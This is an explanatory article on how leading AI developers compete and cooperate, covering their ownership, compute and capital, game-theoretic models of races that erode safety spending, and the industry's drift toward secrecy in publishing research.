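# Collaboration and competition among leading AI developers

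## The companies and how they came to compete

The leading AI developers are the small group of companies that train the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI are the best known in the United States. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, but so far they have mattered more for the money and computing hardware they provide to the others. All these companies compete for customers, staff, chips and investment. They also sell to one another and own stakes in one another, and most of them share information about dangerous uses of their products. These relationships affect safety, because a company that wants to spend longer testing a model has to consider what its competitors will release in the meantime.

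### Frontier models and access to them

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one and the same model drafts contracts, writes software and looks for security holes, whether or not its makers aimed at any of these in particular. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for instance, are general-purpose models that happen to be extraordinarily good at cyber tasks, as Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee. (Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit through which six large developers work on safety.)

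Because the definition of the frontier includes the phrase "at the time," which models count as frontier models changes, and lately it has changed quickly. Google launched a model called Gemini 4 Argon in late September 2026 and dropped it from its Gemini app's menu about seven weeks later, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026).

A *developer*, or *lab*, is a company that trains its own frontier models. Thousands of other firms are customers of these developers and build products on their models.

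Those customers rarely get the model itself. A trained model is a very large file of numbers (its *weights*), and most developers keep that file on servers they control. They sell *API access*, which lets a customer's software send text to the model through a programming interface and receive the reply. Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's current top model for general use, costs $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million tokens received, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A competitor that holds the weights can copy the model, alter it and strip out its protections, whereas one with API access sees only the replies. Meta was more open for years, letting outsiders download the weights of its Llama models.

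These protections are called *safeguards*, and they limit harmful behaviour or misuse. Developers train some into the model and place others around it, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Safeguards can be separated from a model's abilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it to everyone because of them. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work have to apply for it.

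### What it takes to build one

AI developers need researchers, data, compute and capital. They can share or compete for each of these, and their reasons differ by resource.

Researchers know a lot that they haven't published, such as which training runs failed and why. They can share this knowledge by publishing it, take it to a new employer, or leave in a group to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did.

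Copying data (text, code, images, recordings) does not use it up, so two labs can train on the same public web pages without conflict. Conflict arises over data that someone controls: a publisher's archive, the record of what users type into a chatbot, and increasingly the replies of a rival's model. A lab can train a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Meserole points out that the student acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. The industry calls this practice *adversarial distillation* when a company does it at scale and against the rival's terms of use, and it requires only API access.

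*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train models and to run them for customers. A chip that one lab is using for a training run is unavailable to every other lab, so labs can share chips only by taking turns. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026, ahead of its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Compute was its biggest expense, at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Even developers with enough money cannot always get the chips they want. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic told investors that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co., which makes the most advanced chips for much of the industry, has at times been unable to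 meet demand.

Capital pays for the rest, and labs need it early. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, so it had used very little. It holds this money because it has to commit to data centres years before it knows how many customers will want them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company could go bankrupt if it planned for revenue to grow tenfold in a year and it grew only fivefold. Its listing in November 2026 raised a further $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Before the listing, only a handful of companies could supply as much as a young lab needed, as the journalist Weise (2026) observes in *Tech’s biggest companies will see a giant payday from Anthropic’s IPO*,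 and the largest of them had AI ambitions of their own.

### Three departures from the incumbent

That last fact explains much about how the industry's companies are related. Researchers and founders have repeatedly left a dominant company and then needed money from one.

Google bought DeepMind, a London research firm, in 2014. It already had a strong research group, Google Brain, and in 2023 it merged the two into Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a non-profit, in large part because they worried that Google would otherwise have no serious rival in AI. Amazon was among the first donors, Weise reports, but it declined when OpenAI sought a major partner a few years later. Microsoft accepted and invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI came to depend on the company.

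In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left to found Anthropic after disagreements over OpenAI's direction and approach to safety. Anthropic's early backers were mostly wealthy individuals, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose business collapsed in late 2022, leaving Anthropic's future in doubt. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. According to Weise, its success and the prestige it gave Microsoft made every other large technology company rush to establish a position, and in 2023 both Google and Amazon first invested in Anthropic.

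Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, founded xAI in 2023. He merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in early 2026. By June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) was listing SpaceX beside OpenAI as the competition Anthropic had to beat.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to write their purpose into their legal form to keep investors from taking over. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the co-founders casts 50.1% of the votes on most other questions. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

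### Who is who in late 2026

| Company | Main AI product | Leading model, November 2026 | Principal owner or backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | GPT-6.2 Astra | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation; Microsoft |
| Google | Gemini | Gemini 4 Carbon | Alphabet, its listed parent |
| Anthropic | Claude | Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 for approved users) | Listed; Amazon about 14.7%, Google about 13.7% |
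| Meta | Meta AI | Muse Wonder | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg controls the vote |
| xAI | Grok | Grok 4.7 | SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Copilot, Azure cloud | Its own MAI family; also sells Claude | Listed |
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services | Its own Nova family; also sells Claude | Listed |

The leading models score close together. Jagran Josh reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several tests into one index, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and GPT-6.2 Astra 62. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched on 18 November as a faster and cheaper model, scored 61, one point more than Carbon, the supposed flagship. When scores are this close, the ranking can depend on the choice of test. For example, OpenAI says that Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional assignments, at a twentieth of the running cost, according to Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra*,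 though this is OpenAI's claim about its own product.

Meta and xAI are far enough behind that the choice of test probably doesn't explain the gap. Carbon scored 59 on the same index when it was released, while Meta's Muse Wonder had 50 and xAI's Grok 4.7 had 34, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers*. On that measure, it is reasonable to question whether Grok 4.7 is a frontier model. Its owner, SpaceX, is still a serious competitor for chips and money, having raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News.

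Meta is mainly a developer and pays for its models with advertising revenue. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify because they rent out computing power, invest in the labs, sell the labs' models to their own cloud customers and train competing models. Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which most of the industry depends, but it has also become an investor. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2026 that a few years earlier the company had not been in a position to put billions into Anthropic, according to Weise. That had changed by November 2025, when Nvidia and Microsoft together announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to Mint's *Claude AI chatbot maker Anthropic planning IPO in 2026, says report*. Nvidia and its competitor AMD then bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing,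 as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports.

### Rival, supplier, investor, safety partner

Four relationships recur among these companies, and it helps to keep them apart.

- *Rivals* sell to the same customers, or bid for the same researchers and chips.
- A *supplier* sells another company something it needs: chips, cloud computing, or access to a model.
- An *investor* owns part of another company, or has lent it money on terms that allow repayment in shares.
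- *Partners in safety work* exchange warnings, test results or methods that are meant to prevent harm.

Google is at once Anthropic's rival, supplier, investor and fellow member of an industry body. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Google released Carbon within about a day, and both companies pitched their models at difficult software, security and scientific work. Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips that Google designed, and Google sells Claude through its cloud. Google was due to hold 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Meserole testified that all the forum's members have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

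Google profits when Claude does well, but Alphabet's shareholders still depend far more on Google's own products. Each dollar on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.8 billion to Google, but the whole stake comes to no more than about 4% of Alphabet's market value, by Asianet Newsable's calculation. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Weise that the Anthropic relationship had added more than $1 trillion each to the market values of Amazon and Google, mostly through selling it computing power and reselling its models. This effect is very hard to isolate, and his estimate could be off by a lot. If it is even roughly right, Google earns more from Claude's success through these sales than through its stake in Anthropic.

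Google's stake doesn't let it direct Anthropic, because the shares carry no votes. Any leverage Google has comes from supplying Anthropic with cloud services. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic warned investors that its cloud providers can see its pricing and could favour their own models, and that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly, time-consuming".

Nearly all of this is also true of Amazon, but SpaceX's position is different. SpaceX competes with Anthropic through Grok and has also become a very large supplier, as Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on its computing power. But xAI is not among the six members that Meserole named, so it is not covered by the agreement that lets Google and Anthropic warn each other of a threat.

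## Why competition might reduce spending on safety

Testing a model before release and building safeguards both take time and money. A developer that skips some of this work can release sooner. Its rivals then have a reason to skip some too, if only to keep up, and they may all end up selling riskier products than any of them wanted. This is called a *race to the bottom*. Whether it happens depends on what the companies want, what they know about each other and who bears the losses when something goes wrong. Simple mathematical models make it easier to see which of these factors matter.

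### A race with one winner

The usual starting point is a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has only a few parts:

- *Number of teams*, n.
- *Capability*, c: how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ.
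- *Safety*, s: how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- *Enmity*, e: how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team chooses only its level of safety, s. Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety reduces its speed by one unit, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, only the winner's level of safety affects the outcome. With probability s the winner's AI works, which is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everybody. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

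When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, where s is the leader's safety level. Just below that level, the follower wins and succeeds with a probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to D/e (or up to 1, if D/e is larger) and still win. Armstrong and colleagues give this result without the algebra shown here, which confirms it.

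If the gap D is 0.2 and the enmity e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2, but its expected payoff would be no higher than the 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 it gets by losing. If enmity falls to 0.2 while the technology and the gap stay the same, the follower minds losing less. The leader can then choose complete safety, a level of 1, because the follower gets 0.8 whether it overtakes or not.

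It is unclear what enmity between companies means. A developer beaten by a careful rival loses revenue, but its staff and owners still share in whatever good the technology does. Some developers also profit directly from a rival's success. Google profits from Anthropic's, for example, which should lower its enmity towards Anthropic, but nothing comparable lowers Anthropic's enmity towards Google. The model's assumption that every team feels the same enmity towards every other therefore fits these companies poorly.

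The formula D/e also supports an argument for staying ahead, which is that a developer can use its lead to be more cautious. Doubling the lead doubles the level of safety that the leader can maintain, up to the maximum. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes a similar point about races without a finish line: the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Some developers' safety policies now make their duties depend on how close their rivals are. But the Oxford model assigns the lead by chance. A real developer has to win its lead first, perhaps by cutting the same precautions that it means to restore later, and its rivals will respond while it does so. If the close scores of the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are even a rough guide to D, none of the three currently has much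 of a lead.

### More teams, and what they know

Adding competitors usually makes the race more dangerous. Suppose n teams are racing and none knows even its own capability. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But its AI will be riskier if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). Safety therefore falls as n grows, because each team is less likely to win and its own precautions are less likely to matter.

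The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with µ set to 2. At that value, the gap in capability between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
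| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Nobody knows the real values of µ or e, so the pattern in these percentages is more useful than the exact figures, which are not forecasts. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams nearly always does. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI promised something similar in 2018, when it said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building advanced AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

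The rows show that, surprisingly, danger goes up as teams learn more. A strong team that knows only its own capability will assume that it is probably ahead, so it has little reason to cut corners. It has more reason to do so if it learns that a rival is right behind. When capabilities are private, a dangerous winner can emerge only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the top two teams only need to be close together.

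There are exceptions even within the model. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and enmity e = 0.2, the chance of disaster is about 72% when each team knows only its own capability and about 35% when both capabilities are public. The chance falls because, when enmity is low, a team that can see it is well ahead can safely slow down.

How widely the result applies also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption in a model of two states competing for a military technology. The model keeps the one-for-one trade between safety and speed but adds luck, governed by a parameter m called *decisiveness*. A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time when m is 1 and about 98% of the time when m is 20. Publishing capabilities then has two opposing effects.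 Some competitors find out that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut safety, while others find out that they are close and cut it drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high.

AI developers constantly compare their models in public, so their situation is closest to the case of public information. Decisiveness looks fairly low for ordinary product releases, where several companies sell similar models and a small lead does not win the whole market, but this is a guess and too unreliable to depend on. Decisiveness would be much higher if the first company to reach some threshold could shut the others out.

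### Sharing safety methods

The information that raises risk in these models is about who is ahead, so they are not an argument against sharing safety *methods*. A rival learns little about who is ahead from a better way to test a model or filter its outputs. Such a method also changes how much speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, which the Oxford model holds fixed. Suppose both teams learn a method that halves this amount, from one unit of speed to half a unit. To overtake, the follower in the earlier example would have to give up twice as much safety as before, and the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.8 without losing its lead, up from 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues list shared discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of trust.

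Sharing can also backfire because people take more risks when each risk is smaller. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster harms both states.

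In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the leader is one step of knowledge ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version. Above about 20%, the leader waits as well, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. Reducing the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore make each use of it safer but raise the total chance of disaster, because both states would now deploy it. Reducing the risk further would lower the total chance of disaster, since both states would already be deploying that version.

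The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who deploy their riskiest technology regardless. Companies are presumably less hostile to one another than rival states, so the warning is, if anything, more relevant to them. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety research until it is advanced enough to cut the risk substantially, though they don't conclude that such research is harmful. The advice to wait is hard to follow because nobody measures the chance of disaster from an AI model to within a few percentage points.

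Their model also differs from the Oxford model on close races. When enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with cruder technology, a gap is most dangerous, because the laggard takes more risks to win. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely, so it becomes more careful. If the laggard is hopelessly far behind, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and a close race is more dangerous than a gap.

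A little experimental evidence supports the idea that developers who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers traced unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and appetite for risk. However, each player's risk fell only on that player, so the experiment doesn't test how people treat a danger they impose on others, and volunteers in a game are in a very different position from a company's board.

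A leader might be able to trade discoveries for a laggard's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions the pact enforces itself, because each side loses something it values if the other withdraws.

### What makes cooperation easier

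Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, gave up the detail of the race models for something more general. In their account a company *cooperates* if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level and *defects* if it does not. Cooperating companies can go on competing over everything else. For one company there are four possible outcomes:

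| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Company cooperates** | a | b |
| **Company defects** | c | d |

If the company thinks that its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is rational when pa + (1 − p)b is greater than pc + (1 − p)d. Askell and colleagues read five factors off this inequality:

- *High trust*: the company is more confident that its rival will cooperate (a higher p).
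- *Shared upside*: both gain more when both cooperate (a higher a).
- *Low exposure*: the company loses less if it is careful and its rival isn't (a higher b).
- *Low advantage*: it gains less by exploiting a careful rival (a lower c).
- *Shared downside*: both suffer more when neither is careful (a lower d).

In an invented example, a company gains 4 if both it and its rival cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if it alone defects and 0 if only its rival does. The company then gains more by defecting whatever its rival does, so trusting its rival gives it no reason to cooperate. If the gain from defecting alone falls to 3, perhaps because customers now avoid a company that they catch cutting corners, cooperating becomes rational for any company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Trust-building exercises, such as letting a rival test one's models, are therefore much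 more useful once something has reduced the reward for cheating.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. A developer can be careful early on to earn trust, and it can retaliate later against a rival that cheats. Both trust and distrust reinforce themselves, so one visible betrayal may do a lot of damage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their two-way choice is a simplification. Real companies invest in safety to varying degrees, may underinvest without meaning to, and often cannot tell whether a rival has kept its word.

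Close competition makes cooperation harder in this framework as well, because a small concession may decide who leads. Disagreement about the danger also makes it harder. A company that thinks the risk is tiny sees little harm in defecting, and a more worried competitor that knows this doesn't expect its own caution to be matched. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links this to the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone.

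### Customers, courts and the race to the top

All these models leave out most of what normally keeps products safe. Drug companies also gain a great deal by being first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers make drug companies pay for a larger share of the harm they cause. Together, these forces raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people accept.

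The same forces could in principle produce a *race to the top*, in which one developer adopts a safeguard, customers or regulators come to expect it, and the others have to match it. In the table above, customers who pay more for safe products raise a and b, while lawsuits, fines and lost reputation lower c and d. If these effects are strong enough that a exceeds c and b exceeds d, a developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. A safeguard can also open up a market, as Claude Fable's did for Anthropic.

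Being first may also matter less than the race models assume, which would give developers less reason to give up safety for speed. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that this is often worth more than a head start.

One reason competition might reduce spending on safety is that customers can reward only the safety they can see. A bank that uses a model to handle complaints will notice if the model gives wrong answers or leaks account details, and it can switch to another supplier. It cannot easily tell whether the developer spent four weeks or ten testing the model's ability to help people make weapons. Even the developer may not know how dangerous the model is.

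Another reason is that much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on people who did not buy it. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which governments can use to suppress political speech. A company that builds in protections against such use may not recover the cost from its customers, because they are not the people harmed. Microsoft responded to this problem by asking for regulation that would bind every supplier.

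Liability also works worst for the largest harms. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so its owners lose no more from a disaster that costs a hundred times the company's value than from one that just bankrupts it. Courts are slow, too. If AI advances in sudden jumps, a company might gain a decisive advantage before customers or judges can respond. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, grants that there may be some profit in safety where the market or the fear of regulation demands it, but doubts that this profit survives fierce competition intact.

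The theoretical case for a race to the top is good for faults that customers notice, but weak for the rare catastrophes that the race models are mostly about.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think that competition makes caution impossible often describe AI development as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. On this view, each company or country would like everyone to slow down, but does better by racing, whatever the others do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out this reasoning for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and then reject it. They argue that its supporters overestimate the benefits of winning, underestimate the risks, and overlook that racing makes opponents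 more likely to race.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, had made the case with three small games. In each, two players choose whether to build something at a cost of 1. In the *arms race*, a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. In the *suicide race*, any building at all destroys everything, and each player loses 10. The *safety-or-suicide race* is a coin toss between the two. Her rules give these payoffs to one player:

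| Game | Neither builds | Builds alone | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the safety-or-suicide race, each side's best move is to hold back if its rival holds back and build if its rival builds. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. With Grace's numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45% and a stag hunt from 45% to 90%. Above 90%, nobody should build. Grace acknowledges that she made up the payoffs, and claims only that one cannot assume the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

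*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, works out where the switch occurs in general. The threshold depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance of disaster has to exceed 50% before mutual restraint becomes stable. If disaster is nine times as bad, the chance has to exceed 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. How much each side dreads losing does not affect the threshold. Above it, an agreement to hold back needs no punishment to keep it going, but each side needs good evidence that the other is complying. This bears directly on the 2026 proposals to slow down together.

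A lot then depends on whose gains and losses one counts. A commenter on the essay objected that winning might let a particular decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. The author doubted that government officials think this way but accepted that the heads of AI companies very well might. A chief executive who thinks this way again faces a prisoner's dilemma, even at levels of risk that almost anyone else would find appalling.

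Grace also built a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and part of each player's safety work protects the other. In one of her cases, the rival does no safety work, half of any safety work carries over to it, and an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom. The best choice in the model is, counterintuitively, to put all effort into safety and let the rival win, because a rival's win with half the benefit of that work is better than one's own win with no safety work at all. That calculation takes the rival's behaviour as fixed. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides choose, they found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety work matters more relative to the winner's, because safety is then partly a public good and each side is tempted to leave the work to the other.

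Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) argues that much of the confusion about the AI race comes from mixing up what people are doing with what is in their interest. She imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so the fact that they are hurrying is no evidence that hurrying is wise.

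Her argument is about whether to build a technology that might kill everyone, but developers seldom face that question so directly. More often, they are deciding whether to spend another three weeks testing a model that is slightly better than the last one. The chance that this release causes a catastrophe is probably small, and a rival is almost certain to launch a model within days. Each decision like this can look like a prisoner's dilemma, even if the whole series is a stag hunt.

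## Published research, joint papers and secrecy

A developer deciding how long to test its next model can learn something about its rivals from the research papers, test results and sometimes whole models they publish. Publications reveal who is ahead, which can make a race more dangerous, but they also reveal safety methods, which usually make it less dangerous. Over the past decade the leading developers have become much more secretive about how they build their models. They still publish a good deal of safety research, though outsiders can't tell how much they hold back.

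| Channel | What a rival can learn | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A method, and evidence that it works | Failed attempts, and the engineering needed at full scale |
| Open weights | The finished model, including its size and internal design | The training data, and often the training code |
| System card | Results of capability and safety tests, and which safeguards the model has | How the developer built the model |
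| Conference | What other researchers are working on, and what they think of each other's results | Whatever their employers have told them not to discuss |

A *system card*, which Google calls a *model card*, is the report a developer publishes about a new model's tests and safeguards. Rivals can also gain unpublished knowledge by hiring a developer's staff or through adversarial distillation.

### The transformer

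In June 2017, eight researchers working at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Most translation software at the time read sentences word by word and carried a running summary forward, which was slow and tended to lose track of earlier words. A transformer handles all the words at once. For each word, it calculates a set of weights that add up to 1 and uses them to blend in information from the other words. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", a well-trained model might give "trophy" a large weight when it processes "it".

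These calculations don't depend on one another's results, so they suit chips that do many calculations in parallel. Google's researchers trained their English-to-French model in three and a half days on eight chips, which a well-equipped university could also have done. The model outperformed the best earlier single model and took a small fraction of the computation to train.

Within a year, OpenAI built on the design by training a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books. The resulting line of models is called GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". Márquez and Mora, in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, describe Google as wanting to stop helping its rivals in this way.

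Google had also built on research published by others. Its researchers adapted the idea of attention from academic work, some of it by Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal, and its 2018 BERT model drew partly on what OpenAI had published about GPT. Someone else might well have developed the transformer a little later. Still, Google paid for the research and a competitor turned it into ChatGPT, so Google's managers understandably became warier about publishing.

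### The move towards secrecy

OpenAI was the first to say openly that it was withholding technical details. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave many test results but left out the model's size, design, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

Google DeepMind kept its reputation for openness for longer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had tightened its publication rules. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on generative AI that DeepMind considers "strategic" now wait six months before publication, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer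 papers for general use now," said one researcher quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

A six-month delay in publishing is long in an industry where a leading model can disappear from an app's menu after seven weeks. By the time a paper comes out, rivals may have found the method or moved on to a better one. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that the rules would stifle innovation. Slower sharing of ways to make models more capable is not obviously bad for safety.

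The scientists' other, more worrying complaint is that DeepMind held back work that showed Google's own models performing worse, and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If that is right, published comparisons probably make models look better than they are, because unfavorable results are less likely to appear. The evidence is anonymous testimony, some of it from people who had left, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

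The shift seems to have continued. According to a July 2026 Financial Times report, summarised in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, Google had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year. AlphaFold is the protein-structure system behind DeepMind's Nobel Prize.

Some safety documents have also come out late. Google told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which people could already use, was "forthcoming". A week later it still hadn't published one, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). OpenAI's system card for Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from web sources, came out weeks after the product. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety pledges, as Nolan reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach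 of trust’* (2025).

### Measuring transparency

The most systematic evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. (A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model, whether or not it is at the frontier.) For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators, each worth one point:

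- *Upstream* (34 points): the data, computing power, energy and money that went into the model.
- *Model* (30 points): its properties, abilities, risks and safeguards, and the tests behind any claims about them.
- *Downstream* (36 points): who uses it and for what, how the company enforces its rules, and whether it reports incidents.

The researchers asked each company to file a report on its main model. Seven did. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information, using AI agents to help search. They then gave the companies a chance to clarify their practices.

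| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The fall in the average from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them stricter. Part of the earlier rise also came from a change in method, because in 2024 companies could earn points by disclosing new information directly to the index.

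Some of the decline in transparency is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI disclosed nothing about its training data, its model's risks or what it does to reduce them.

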